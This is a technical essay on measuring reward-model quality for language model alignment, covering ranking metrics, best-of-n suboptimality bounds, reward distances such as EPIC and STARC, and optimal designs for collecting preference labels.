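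Margin weights fix this if the poor responses are about equally poor, but not if one is harmless nonsense and another is dangerous advice, because the margin between those two is large. Position discounts reduce the weight of every pair near the bottom, whatever the margin. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) describes a version of Kendall's tau in which the penalty for an inversion depends on its position. With its example weights, the penalty is 1/4 for swapping the top two responses and 1/16 for swapping the next two. Model A is better by this measure because its mistake is lower in the ranking.

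Using a position discount means assuming that the policy rarely returns low-ranked responses. This assumption is reasonable for best-of-16 but wrong for the KL-regularised policy with $\beta=1$, which returns the worst of the three responses 41% of the time when it uses Model A's scores.

### Spearman's correlation and top-1 accuracy in one experiment

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) report several of these measures together in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. They trained language models on rankings of five responses with a family of methods called f-RPO. The responses came from four models of different strengths, and another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, ranked them. They kept a prompt only if each response scored at least 0.5 above the next, which removed near-ties and left 2,279 of 3,854 prompts. They then ranked the responses to 369 test prompts by the average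 log-probability per token that each trained model gave them.

The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. The last row is a calculation for a hypothetical ranker that always puts the worst response last and orders the other four at random.

| Method | Spearman's correlation | Pairs ordered correctly | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.439 | 67.9% | 29.3% |
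| PL-DPO | 0.453 | 68.5% | 30.5% |
| Mallows-RCPO | 0.467 | 69.1% | 29.8% |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.483 | 69.8% | 29.8% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.486 | 70.0% | 28.4% |
| Worst last, the rest at random | 0.500 | 70.0% | 25.0% |

The method with the highest Spearman's correlation has a lower top-1 accuracy than the untrained model. The difference is only about three test prompts, so it is weak evidence that training made the model worse at finding the best response. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, both measures improved. With f-RPO and reverse KL, Spearman's correlation rose from $-0.04$ to 0.15 and top-1 accuracy rose from 20% to 27%.

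The hypothetical ranker matches the best Spearman's correlation and pairwise accuracy in the table, although it cannot tell the other four responses apart. A similar effect may explain part of the real results. Before Haldar and colleagues removed the close rankings, the weakest of the four models had written the lowest-ranked response on 80% of prompts, so a ranker could have ordered many of the pairs correctly just by recognising that model's writing.

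## Why a small ranking error can leave a large gap

A reward model can order nearly every pair of responses correctly and still rank the worst response first. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 responses whose true rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The reward model scores every response correctly except the worst, which it scores just above 1. This inverts the 999 pairs that include the worst response, or 0.2% of all 499,500 pairs. Kendall's tau is 0.996 and Spearman's correlation is 0.994, yet the greedy policy returns the worst response, so the suboptimality gap is 1, the largest possible.

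Weighting pairs by their margins hardly changes this. The weighted accuracy is still 99.7% because one response appears in so few of the pairs. Top-1 accuracy reveals the error, since it is zero on this prompt. A developer testing the model on random pairs would need about 1,500 for a 95% chance of seeing even one inversion, which would look like an ordinary mistake.

A large ranking error can also leave no gap, so neither measure bounds the other. A reward model that puts the best response first and reverses the order of the other 999 inverts 99.8% of the pairs, but its gap is zero.

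Best-of-n is safer than the greedy policy here, as long as $n$ is small. The table assumes the reference model produces all 1,000 responses with equal probability.

| Samples | Chance of drawing the worst response | Average true reward | With correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.927 | 0.942 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.940 | 0.969 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.896 | 0.991 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.367 | 0.999 |

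The average reward peaks at about 31 samples. Beyond about 690 samples, best-of-n does worse than picking a response at random. The ranking error is 0.2% in every row, so a developer can't use it to predict which row will apply.

### Pairwise error and expected reward

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* studies this problem in general. Its pairwise error $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the reward model ranks two responses drawn independently from the reference model in the wrong order. A pair tied in only one of the two rewards counts as half an error. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.002.

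The paper shows that a small pairwise error does not imply a small squared error, or the reverse. If every score is 100 times the true reward, the pairwise error is zero, but the squared error can be enormous. Conversely, suppose 10% of the reference model's responses are excellent, with a true reward of 1, and the rest are poor, with true rewards between 0 and 0.005. If the reward model adds or subtracts 0.01 at random, its squared error is only 0.0001, but its pairwise error is at least 20%. Nearly all of these inversions are harmless, since the poor responses differ by at most 0.005.

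The paper's main negative result concerns any algorithm that samples from the reference model and looks at the scores. It compares the algorithm with a better policy, the comparator, and uses a coverage measure $\mathcal E_M$. This is the total amount by which the comparator's probabilities exceed $M$ times the reference model's. The construction goes as follows:

1. The reference model produces a response from some region $S$ with probability $1/M$. The reward model gives every response in $S$ the same high score and every other response zero.
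2. A part of $S$, which the reference model produces with probability $\varepsilon$, has a true reward of zero. The rest of $S$ has a true reward of $V$, and everything outside $S$ has a true reward of zero.
3. The comparator draws only from the good part of $S$, so it earns $V$.

The scores don't distinguish the good part of $S$ from the bad part. Whatever the algorithm does, we can put the bad part where the algorithm samples most, so that at least a share $\varepsilon M$ of its choices from $S$ is bad and it loses at least $\varepsilon M V$. The pairwise error is at most $\varepsilon$ and the coverage measure is $\varepsilon M$, and neither depends on $V$. With $M=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the loss is at least 0.01 when $V$ is 1 and at least 100 when $V$ is 10,000.

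This proof requires rewards with no upper limit, although most of the paper assumes a known maximum. If the range of rewards is limited, pairwise error gives a weak bound on the loss. Without ties, best-of-n misses the best response in its draw only if the learned reward inverts at least one of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs in that draw. Its expected loss compared with correct scores is therefore at most $\varepsilon\,n(n-1)/2$ times the range. In the example, the bound for 16 samples is 0.24, while the actual loss is 0.015. With 33 or more samples, the bound exceeds the range.

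The paper can prove a better bound for the win rate, the probability that a policy's response has a higher true reward than a random response from the reference model, counting ties as half. For best-of-n, the comparator's lead in win rate is at most a constant times

$$n\,\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)+\mathcal E_M,\qquad M=\frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

The first term grows with $n$ because best-of-n can make a response up to $n$ times as likely as under the reference model, so inversions can become up to $n$ times as common. The second term shrinks with $n$ because more samples make it easier to match the comparator. No algorithm of this kind can improve on the guarantee for the best choice of $n$ by more than a logarithmic factor across all problems.

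Win rate is easier to bound because a bad response can lose at most one comparison, however bad it is. But this also means the win rate falls by the same amount whether the overrated response is dull or tells someone to take a fatal dose of a drug. I would also want the expected reward when some responses could do serious harm.

The paper also proposes changing best-of-n to return a random response from the top $1/M$ of the sample instead of the highest-scoring one. The guarantee becomes $\mathcal E_M+M\varepsilon+1/n$, up to a constant, so drawing more samples no longer makes it worse. In the example with $M=20$, a very large sample leads to a nearly uniform choice among the 50 highest-scoring responses. One of these is the worst response, so the policy returns it 2% of the time and earns 0.956 on average, compared with at most 0.940 for best-of-n.

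### Squared error and coverage

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* starts from the squared error instead. Let $s^2$ be the average squared difference between the score and the true reward, over responses from the reference model. The quality of the guarantee also depends on how well the reference model covers the comparator's responses:

$$C=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

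Here $\pi^*$ is the comparator. If it always returns one response, and the reference model produces that response 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. In the example with 1,000 responses, $C$ is 1,000 for a comparator that always returns the best response and 20 for one that picks at random from the best 50.

The regret is the comparator's expected true reward minus that of the policy. If true rewards and scores lie between 0 and $R$, and $n$ is large enough compared with $C$, the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

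$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/s)}{n}+s\sqrt n.$$

The first term falls as $n$ grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the comparator's. The second term grows because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated response.

The factor $\sqrt n$ comes from the worst case for a fixed mean squared error $s^2$. Suppose the reward model is accurate except on a group of bad responses, which the reference model produces with probability $\delta$ and the reward model overrates by $s/\sqrt\delta$. If $\delta$ is much smaller than $1/n$, best-of-n will rarely draw one of them. If $\delta$ is much larger, it will easily draw one, but the overrating is smaller. The worst case is $\delta$ near $1/n$, where the draw probably includes an overrated response and the loss is about $s\sqrt n$. The example with 1,000 responses is this worst case for $n=1{,}000$. Its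 squared error is 0.001, so $s\sqrt n = 1$, the whole reward range.

The paper proves that such problems exist for every $n$ above a small constant, up to logarithmic factors, even when coverage is good. This doesn't mean that more samples always hurt, because the hard problem changes with $n$, as in Das and colleagues' lower bound, and the loss on any one problem can't exceed the range of the rewards. But a developer usually can't tell at what $n$ the harm begins, and that point may differ between prompts. In one of the paper's experiments, on GSM8K math problems, accuracy rose with $n$ at first and then fell.

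With a well-chosen $n$, best-of-n has regret of order $(R\,C s^2)^{1/3}$, ignoring logarithms. No algorithm can guarantee regret below about $\sqrt{C s^2}$. If a better reward model divides $s$ by eight, the best-of-n guarantee falls by a factor of four, while this lower limit falls by a factor of eight. Best-of-n can reach the lower limit, up to a logarithm, when $C$ is close to the largest value of $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$.

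The paper's own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the limit without this condition. It aims to sample from

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\!\Big\{0,\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one and the developer chooses $\beta$. Responses that score below $\lambda$ get no probability. Above $\lambda$, the probability grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially, so a very high score can't dominate. With $\beta=0.005$ in the example, the policy returns the worst response about 2% of the time and earns about 0.95, however many samples the algorithm draws beyond the number it needs.

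The pessimistic algorithm may have only a small practical advantage. According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N*, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ mostly beat it in the experiments, either in performance or in the number of samples needed. The pessimistic algorithm is less sensitive to a poor choice of $n$, but it also has a parameter to tune.

### Distances between reward functions

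Both guarantees use errors averaged over the reference model's responses. Researchers in reinforcement learning have also looked for a distance between two reward functions that is small only when a policy optimised for one also does well under the other. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) motivates the search with an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent behaves perfectly until state A becomes unreachable, and then it goes to C instead of B. This is the same mistake as Model A's, and it shows why testing a trained policy in one environment may not reveal a bad reward function.

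Their distance is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes differences that can't change the best policy. When each prompt is a single step, this means subtracting the average reward for that prompt. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over some chosen distribution of responses, and sets

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation. With equal weight on the three responses from earlier, Model A is 0.84 from the true reward and Model B is 0.04 from it. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls EPIC a pseudometric, meaning two different functions can be at distance zero. This is useful because a shift or a positive rescaling doesn't change which policy is best.

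For a single step, Gleave and colleagues' theorem bounds the regret by $16L\,\lVert r^*\rVert_2\,D$, where $\lVert r^*\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. The coverage factor $L$ is the largest ratio between either optimal policy's probability for a response and that response's probability in the chosen distribution. In the example with 1,000 responses, the distance $D$ is only 0.055, but $L$ is 1,000 because the greedy policy always returns one response. The bound is then hundreds of times larger than the reward range, so it is correct but of no use to the developer.

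*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances with a stronger guarantee about worst-case regret. This regret is the largest loss in true reward, as a share of the possible range, from switching to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly as the original. For a given finite environment, it is bounded above and below by constant multiples of the STARC distance. The paper shows that EPIC gives neither bound on this version of regret, and reports that STARC distances can track it much more closely in experiments. STARC uses the environment's transition probabilities, whereas EPIC was designed to work without them.

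The constants matter as much for STARC as for EPIC. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version of STARC that scales each adjusted reward to length one and halves the distance between them. For a single prompt, this gives the same 0.055 as EPIC with equal weights. But moving from the best response to the worst raises the score and loses all the true reward, so the worst-case regret is 1 and the upper constant must be at least 18. With a million responses and the same kind of error, the distance falls to 0.0017 and the constant must be at least 580.

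STARC also allows other ways of measuring length. If we use the largest entry instead of the root of the summed squares, the halved distance in the example is 0.999. The single bad response determines the result because this measure doesn't average its error with the 999 accurate scores.

All these distances require the true reward, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest training a stand-in on a large human dataset. If the stand-in is within some EPIC distance of the true reward, using it in place of the true reward changes a new model's measured EPIC distance by at most that amount. But someone still has to establish how close the stand-in is to the true reward.

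### Errors in an order learned from comparisons

The example has one response whose score is badly wrong, so it matters whether real comparisons can rule such errors out. Aouad and colleagues prove that they can in the theoretical model described earlier, with normally distributed true rewards and one comparison for every pair of responses. The labels now have Bradley-Terry noise, and each response's score is its share of wins. Let $m$ be the number of responses, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of their true rewards and $\tau$ the noise parameter. With probability at least $1-4/m$, every inverted pair has a margin of at most

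$$\delta_m=8\tau\,e^{4\sigma\sqrt{\log m}/\tau}\sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{m-1}}.$$

The proof first shows that, except in rare cases, every response's share of wins is close to its expected value, because each response takes part in $m-1$ comparisons. A response with a higher true reward also has a higher expected share, and the difference grows at least in proportion to the margin. Chance can therefore reverse the order of two responses only when their rewards are close, so the highest-scoring response in any subset has a true reward within $\delta_m$ of the best in that subset. Even with the rare cases included, the expected loss also goes to zero as $m$ grows.

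The formula isn't useful for real datasets. If $\tau=\sigma$, $\delta_m$ doesn't fall below one standard deviation until there are more than $10^{35}$ responses. The true errors are probably far smaller, since with 774 responses the standard error of a share of wins is at most 0.018. Aouad and colleagues needed the result only to show that label noise doesn't change their scaling law in the long run. They also checked on four prompts whether rewards were normally distributed, and found all four distributions skewed towards low values.

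This proof relies largely on the design of the comparisons, which prevents a response from getting a high score from one lucky label, as the third response could when labelers compared it only once. A reward model trained on separate pairs and applied to new prompts doesn't have this protection.

### A condition that controls both measures

If the reward model estimates every difference in true reward to within $b$, then, as shown earlier, the greedy policy's suboptimality gap is at most $b$ and the model correctly orders every pair with a margin above $b$. This condition doesn't limit the number of inversions, because the model could still reverse every near-tie.

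In the example with 1,000 responses, the largest error in a reward difference is just over 1, so the condition correctly allows for a suboptimality gap as large as the whole reward range. The squared error of 0.001 does not by itself show that such a large gap is possible.

The condition is stricter than necessary for policies that use only the order. If every score is twice the true reward, $b$ is as large as the reward range, yet the order is perfect. For these policies, it is enough that no inverted pair has a margin above $b$, counting ties in score as inversions. When the greedy choice from a set of responses isn't the best in that set, the choice and the best response form an inverted pair, and the loss is their margin. The largest loss over sets of any size is therefore the largest margin of an inverted pair, as it was for sets of two.

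The KL-regularised policy does need accurate differences. Suppose we train one policy on the reward model and another on the true reward, and judge both by true reward minus the KL penalty. If every difference is accurate to within $b$, the first policy scores at most $b$ below the second, by the same argument as for the greedy policy.

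## Choosing which comparisons to collect when the target is the ranking

A developer who cares about the whole order of the responses can choose comparisons that help recover that order. The usual tool is experimental design, the branch of statistics that plans measurements to be as informative as possible. The methods below mostly assume the linear reward described earlier, with weights $\theta^*$ and a difference vector $z$ for each pair of responses.

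### D-optimal and G-optimal designs

A design $\pi$ gives each available comparison a share of the label budget. Suppose for now that each label is a direct measurement of $z^\top\theta^*$ with noise of variance 1. After $T$ labels, the variance of the estimated reward difference for a pair is

$$\frac{1}{T}\,z^\top V_\pi^{-1}z,\qquad V_\pi=\sum_z \pi(z)\,zz^\top.$$

A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of $z^\top V_\pi^{-1}z$, so it minimises the uncertainty for the pair that the data determine least well. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $V_\pi$, which minimises the volume of the confidence region for the weights. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the same designs satisfy both criteria, and that under these designs the largest value of $z^\top V_\pi^{-1}z$ is $d$, the number of weights.

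The value $z^\top V_\pi^{-1}z$ is the rate at which $\log\det V_\pi$ grows when the design gives more weight to $z$. Its average under the design is always $d$, so its maximum is at least $d$. If some pair had a value above $d$, moving a little of the budget to that pair would raise the determinant. A D-optimal design already maximizes the determinant, so no pair has a value above $d$ and the maximum is exactly $d$.

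In Das and colleagues' example with 1,000 ordinary prompts and one odd one, random sampling gives the odd prompt 1/1,001 of the labels, and its value of $z^\top V_\pi^{-1}z$ is 1,001. The optimal design gives half the labels to the odd prompt and half to the ordinary ones, which lowers the value to 2 for every prompt. Random sampling therefore needs about 500 times as many labels as the optimal design to estimate the odd prompt's reward difference equally well.

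With Bradley-Terry labels, each term in $V_\pi$ must also include the factor $\sigma'(z^\top\theta^*)$, so the best design depends on the unknown rewards. A developer can replace the factor with a constant or estimate it as labels arrive, as Das and colleagues' APO does.

### Ranking whole lists

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* applies these ideas to the case where people judge all $K$ responses to a prompt at once. When people rank the responses, the paper puts the difference vectors for prompt $i$ into the columns of a matrix $A_i$ and uses $A_iA_i^\top$ in place of $zz^\top$. The uncertainty about a prompt becomes $\mathrm{tr}(A_i^\top V_\pi^{-1}A_i)$, the sum of the uncertainties about its pairs. The equivalence still holds, so a design that maximises the determinant also minimises the largest uncertainty about any prompt, and the minimum is again $d$. Some optimal design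 uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ prompts, which is 666 for 36 weights, even if there are millions to choose from.

The paper's algorithm, Dope, computes this design and samples $n$ prompts from it, with repeats allowed. It then fits the weights to the feedback and sorts each prompt's responses by score. Dope picks the prompts without using the labels, so a developer can send out the whole batch for labeling at once.

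The paper covers two kinds of feedback. In the first, people give every response a noisy score, and the columns of $A_i$ are the responses' feature vectors. In the second, people rank the responses, and the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to lists. The labeler picks the top response with probability proportional to $e^{r^*}$, then picks each later one the same way from those that remain. For true rewards of 1.00, 0.95 and 0, the correct order has a probability of 31%, and the order with the top two swapped has a probability of 30%.

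With scores, the total squared prediction error on the worst prompt is of order $d^2/n$ with high probability. The expected number of inverted pairs is at most

$$2\sum_{i}\sum_{j<k}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\Delta_{i,j,k}^2\,n}{8d}\Big),$$

where $\Delta_{i,j,k}$ is the margin between responses $j$ and $k$ to prompt $i$. The design keeps the variance of every response's estimated reward at or below $d/n$. To invert a pair, the estimate for at least one of its responses must be off by half the margin, and the chance of that falls exponentially with $\Delta^2n/d$.

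With rankings, the prediction error is of order $K^6d^2/n$, and the chance of inverting a pair is at most $\exp(-\Delta^2n/(CK^4d)+d)$ for some constant $C$. The factor $K^4$ makes the guarantee worse for longer lists, even though ranking a longer list gives more information. The paper takes this factor from an estimation bound by Zhu and colleagues that may not be tight.

Neither bound is useful for close pairs at realistic budgets. For a margin of 0.1 and 36 weights, the bound for scores on a pair's chance of inversion drops below 1 only after people have scored about 20,000 lists. With rankings of five responses and 100 weights, the bound for rankings requires $625C$ million rankings to drop below 1.

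The experiments needed far fewer. In a synthetic test with scores, Dope's ranking loss fell faster than any other method's, though three were close. The table shows the three tests with rankings. The paper averaged its results over 100 runs. It simulated all the feedback from a linear reward, so the reward model's assumptions held exactly.

| Test | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Rounds for the closest rivals' best result | Rounds for Dope to match it |
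|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 400 | 4 | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar | 2,000 | 5 | 500 | 150 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 2,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 300 |

The closest rival on Nectar was APO, which compares pairs. The paper applied it to longer lists by splitting them into pairs, so each APO round appears to give one comparison, while a ranking of five answers contains ten. If so, Dope used about 1,500 comparisons to match what APO did with 500. The Anthropic test is fairer because every list has only two responses, and Dope still needed less than a third as many labels there.

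Dope's design doesn't use the margins, and the same design would suit someone who only wanted accurate reward estimates. According to the paper, its designs may not be optimal for ranking, and a more adaptive version showed no benefit for pairs when tested.

### Choosing small groups from a long list

People can reliably rank a few responses at a time, but not 100. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) extends Dope to choosing among all groups of $K$ responses from a list of $N$ for people to rank. With $N=100$ and $K=10$, there are about 17 trillion groups, too many to enumerate.

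The standard way to compute a D-optimal design is the Frank-Wolfe method. At each step it finds the group whose pairs have the largest total uncertainty and moves part of the budget to it. The new algorithm, DopeWolfe, examines only a random sample of the groups at each step. It also calculates each pair's uncertainty once and reuses it for every group that contains the pair. In theory, the number of steps grows with the ratio of all groups to sampled groups, which is about 170 million when DopeWolfe samples 100,000 groups of ten. Thekumparampil and colleagues report no such slowdown in practice, but they give run times only for groups of three. In that case there are 161,700 possible groups, and about 100 steps were enough.

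They prove that the squared error in the estimated reward differences, averaged over pairs, is of order $K^4d^2/T$ after $T$ rankings. The expected share of inverted pairs is at most

$$\frac{4}{N(N-1)}\sum_{j<k}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{T\gamma^2\Delta_{jk}^2}{2d}\Big)$$

for a positive constant $\gamma$ from the assumptions. They base this exponent on the earlier work on Dope, but the bound above for ranking feedback is weaker, with its factor $K^4$ and the extra $d$. The exact rate is therefore uncertain. They have no lower bound, and argue that the result is probably near-optimal because it resembles a known bound for finding the single best option.

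With simulated rankings in groups of two and three, DopeWolfe had a lower ranking loss than random selection and a clustering method called DBSCAN on all three datasets. Another clustering method, m-medoids, did worse than DopeWolfe on two datasets and needed too much memory to run on the third, Nectar. The Nectar test used 30,000 questions with seven answers each, while the other two each used one question with 100 answers. On those two, DopeWolfe also beat random selection when the datasets' own rankings replaced the simulated ones. Larger groups gave better results for both methods, contrary to what the factor $K^4$ would suggest. The tests didn't include APO or any other method that adapts to the labels.

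### Spending labels where the sign is in doubt

Zhao and Jun aim to get the sign of $z^\top\theta^*$ right for every pair in the pool, so whether a confidence interval includes zero matters more than its width. Suppose one pair has an estimated reward difference of 1.5, give or take 1, and another has 0.1, give or take 0.3. A G-optimal method would try to narrow the first interval because it is wider, even though the sign there is already clear. Zhao and Jun would label the second pair, because its interval includes zero.

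If the true weights were known, their design would be

$$\lambda^*=\arg\min_\lambda\,\max_z\,\frac{\sqrt{z^\top H_\lambda^{-1}z}}{|z^\top\theta^*|},\qquad H_\lambda=\sum_z\lambda_z\,\sigma'(z^\top\theta^*)\,zz^\top.$$

The ratio's numerator is the uncertainty that a G-optimal design controls, and its denominator is the margin. The smallest achievable value of the squared ratio, $\rho^*$, measures how hard the problem is. If all the margins are equal, the denominator does not affect the design.

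Their main example has $d$ pairs with no features in common, so a label on one pair gives no information about the others. Every pair has margin 1 except the last, which has margin $\epsilon$. With ten pairs and $\epsilon=0.1$, the design $\lambda^*$ puts 90% of the labels on the last pair, and $\rho^*$ is about 447. A G-optimal design spreads the labels almost evenly, and its squared ratio is about 4,980, so it needs about 11 times as many labels.

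Since the true weights aren't known, the algorithm works in stages:

1. A warm-up collects labels according to a G-optimal design and fits initial weights.
2. Each round designs comparisons for the pairs whose signs are still in doubt, collects labels and refits the weights. It then settles every pair whose estimated difference exceeds the round's precision, $\epsilon_\ell$, which halves from one round to the next.
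3. When no pair is left, the algorithm requests new labels for all the comparisons from the rounds and fits the final reward model to them. The confidence bound requires this because the algorithm chose the original comparisons in light of earlier labels.

The last stage assumes that people can label the same pair again, which a dataset with one recorded choice per pair doesn't allow.

The developer must know the linear features and $\kappa_0$, the smallest slope $\sigma'$ at any pair's true reward difference. The slope is smallest where the difference is largest, so knowing $\kappa_0$ amounts to knowing the size of the largest difference. The number of warm-up labels grows in proportion to $1/\kappa_0$, so a developer who allows for differences of up to 5 when the largest is really 1 requests about 30 times as many warm-up labels as needed. The developer doesn't need to know the smallest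 margin, but the algorithm will never stop if a pair is exactly tied.

### How close the guarantee comes to the lower bound

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of labels is, apart from rounding, at most

$$c\,\Lambda\Big[\ell^*(\rho^*+\rho_0)+\frac{d\,\gamma(d)}{\kappa_0}\Big].$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\Lambda$ is a logarithm that depends on the pool size and $\delta$, and $\ell^*$ is the number of rounds. The quantity $\gamma(d)$ is 64 times the sum of $d\log 6$ and another logarithm. The term $\rho_0$ is $3\gamma(d)$ times the smallest achievable value of the worst-pair uncertainty $z^\top H_\lambda^{-1}z$, with no margin in the denominator.

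Only $\rho^*$ becomes large when a margin is small. In the example with ten pairs and $\delta=0.05$, $\rho_0$ is about 224,000. With the constants from the proof, the $\rho^*$ term is a seventh as large as the $\rho_0$ term. If the closest margin were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the $\rho^*$ term would be about 12 times as large as the $\rho_0$ term, so the margins affect the bound mainly when some are tiny.

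Zhao and Jun also prove that any algorithm that gets every sign right with probability at least $1-\delta$ needs at least $T^*_{\mathrm{KL}}\log(1/(2.4\delta))$ comparisons on average, where $T^*_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how hard it is to distinguish the true weights from the most similar weights that would reverse a pair. If no true reward difference exceeds $B$, then $T^*_{\mathrm{KL}}\ge 8\sigma'(B)\rho^*$. The factor $8\sigma'(B)$ is 1.6 for $B=1$ and 0.0004 for $B=10$.

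The $\rho^*$ term therefore matches the lower bound up to logarithms and a constant that depends on $B$, but the other terms grow with the square of $\log(1/\delta)$, while the lower bound grows only linearly in $\log(1/\delta)$. In the example with ten pairs, the lower bound is about 1,900 labels for 95% confidence, but the warm-up alone takes about 1.9 million. The paper's title originally included "Nearly Optimal", which the revised version replaced with the more accurate "Towards Optimality".

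### The greedy rule

Zhao and Jun's practical algorithm has no warm-up and doesn't need $\kappa_0$. It labels the pair with the largest value of

$$D(z)-|z^\top\hat\theta|,$$

where $D(z)$ is half the width of the pair's confidence interval. For an interval from $-0.2$ to 0.4, the value is 0.2, the distance by which the shorter side extends past zero. Once an interval excludes zero, the value is negative and the rule turns to other pairs. The formula for $D(z)$ assumes that earlier labels didn't affect the choice of comparisons, so here it serves as a heuristic.

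On the example with $d$ unrelated pairs, Zhao and Jun show that the greedy rule needs about $d+1/\epsilon^2$ labels and APO about $d/\epsilon^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms. They prove no general guarantee for the greedy rule.

The next table compares three allocations on the ten pairs, treated as ten prompts with two responses each. A majority vote decides each pair, and the greedy rule is assumed to have 95% intervals and accurate estimates of the margins. The last column is the sum of the expected suboptimality gaps on all ten prompts.

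| Total labels | Allocation | Labels on the close pair | Labels on each other pair | Chance that all ten are right | Total expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Even | 100 | 100 | 69% | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | Design $\lambda^*$ | 901 | 11 | 60% | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | Greedy rule | 325 | 75 | 82% | 0.018 |
| 3,000 | Even | 300 | 300 | 81% | 0.019 |
| 3,000 | Design $\lambda^*$ | 2,685 | 35 | 98% | 0.016 |
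| 3,000 | Greedy rule | 1,830 | 130 | 98% | 0.0016 |

The design $\lambda^*$ is optimal only when the budget is large. With 1,000 labels, it assigns so few to the clear pairs that the majority sometimes picks the worse response, which adds a loss of 1 each time. The greedy rule keeps labelling the clear pairs for longer and does best at both budgets.

Even so, the greedy rule uses 61% of the 3,000 labels on a pair where a mistake means a loss of only 0.1, because every inversion counts as equally bad. A developer willing to tolerate mistakes on pairs with small margins could stop the staged algorithm early, since after a round with precision $\epsilon_\ell$, with high probability every unresolved pair has a margin of at most $2\epsilon_\ell$.

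### Zhao and Jun's experiments

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. They used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to turn text into features and trained only a linear layer on top. Each method requested labels in batches of 50, and they averaged the results over 50 runs. The greedy rule consistently had higher ranking accuracy than random sampling, APO, a D-optimal method and two other active methods.

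D-optimal selection did well early and then improved slowly. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pair with the smallest estimated reward difference, started slowly and caught up near the end. The greedy rule, which combines their two criteria, did well throughout. In the best-of-8 experiment described earlier, it beat D-optimal selection by less than it beat selective sampling, which takes the first pair whose reward difference has an uncertain sign.

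A practical version of the staged algorithm was tested on synthetic data with 15 weights and 100 pairs. Sixty pairs had margins between 0.61 and 1.00, and forty had margins between about 0.045 and 0.09. This version used 75 warm-up labels and fitted the weights to all the labels collected so far, which the version in the theorem does not do. With about 10,000 labels, and again with 20,000, it settled the signs of more pairs than any of the five other methods. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it concentrated on the forty close pairs, which shared one direction, so its labels gave little information about the other sixty.

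A pair counted as settled when its estimated difference exceeded its estimated uncertainty, which is close to what the algorithm is designed to achieve. The share of pairs whose estimated difference had the correct sign would have been a more independent test. Both budgets also allow at least 100 labels per pair, whereas preference datasets often have one.

### Identifying the top k responses

A developer who wants a shortlist needs to identify the top few responses but doesn't need to rank them all. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, study how to find the best $k$ of $n$ items with as few comparisons as possible. One of their examples is Arena, a public site that ranks language models by people's votes, where a user might want a few finalists to test more carefully.

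An algorithm gets the top $k$ of $n$ items wrong only if it places an item that doesn't belong in the top $k$ above, or level with, one that does. This can happen only in the $k(n-k)$ pairs that have one item in the true top $k$ and one outside it. For the best five of 100 items, that is 475 of the 4,950 pairs. Comparing other pairs can still help by making the estimates more accurate.

Goldberger and Rudi describe the best allocation as a game in which a designer distributes the comparisons and an adversary picks the boundary pair easiest to confuse. Their algorithm updates both players' strategies after every label. It stops when all rewards that reverse a boundary pair fit the data much worse than the current estimate. As $\delta$ goes to zero, the expected number of comparisons matches the lower bound, including the constant.

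For a single prompt with three responses, the lower bound gives the following approximate numbers of comparisons for a 1% chance of error. The numbers are exact only in the limit of small $\delta$.

| Target | True rewards 1.00, 0.95, 0 | True rewards 1.00, 0.05, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 15,000 | under 90 |
| Best two responses | under 90 | 15,000 |
| Full order | 15,000 | 15,000 |

The number of comparisons needed depends mostly on whether the target requires separating two nearly tied responses. With rewards of 1.00, 0.95 and 0, finding the best two responses takes far fewer comparisons than finding the best one. In one simulation, Goldberger and Rudi rejected random problems where the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th items were less than 0.02 apart, because those would have taken too long to run.

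Their method learns a separate reward for each item in one list. It suits a leaderboard, but a reward model must also score responses to new prompts, which requires shared features.

### The ranking target or the margins?

The full order of the responses includes which one is best, so learning the order requires at least as many labels as finding the best response. With rewards of 1.00, 0.05 and 0, it requires more than a hundred times as many. Any reduction in labels therefore has to come from using them better or from a sharper proof, not from choosing the ranking as the target.

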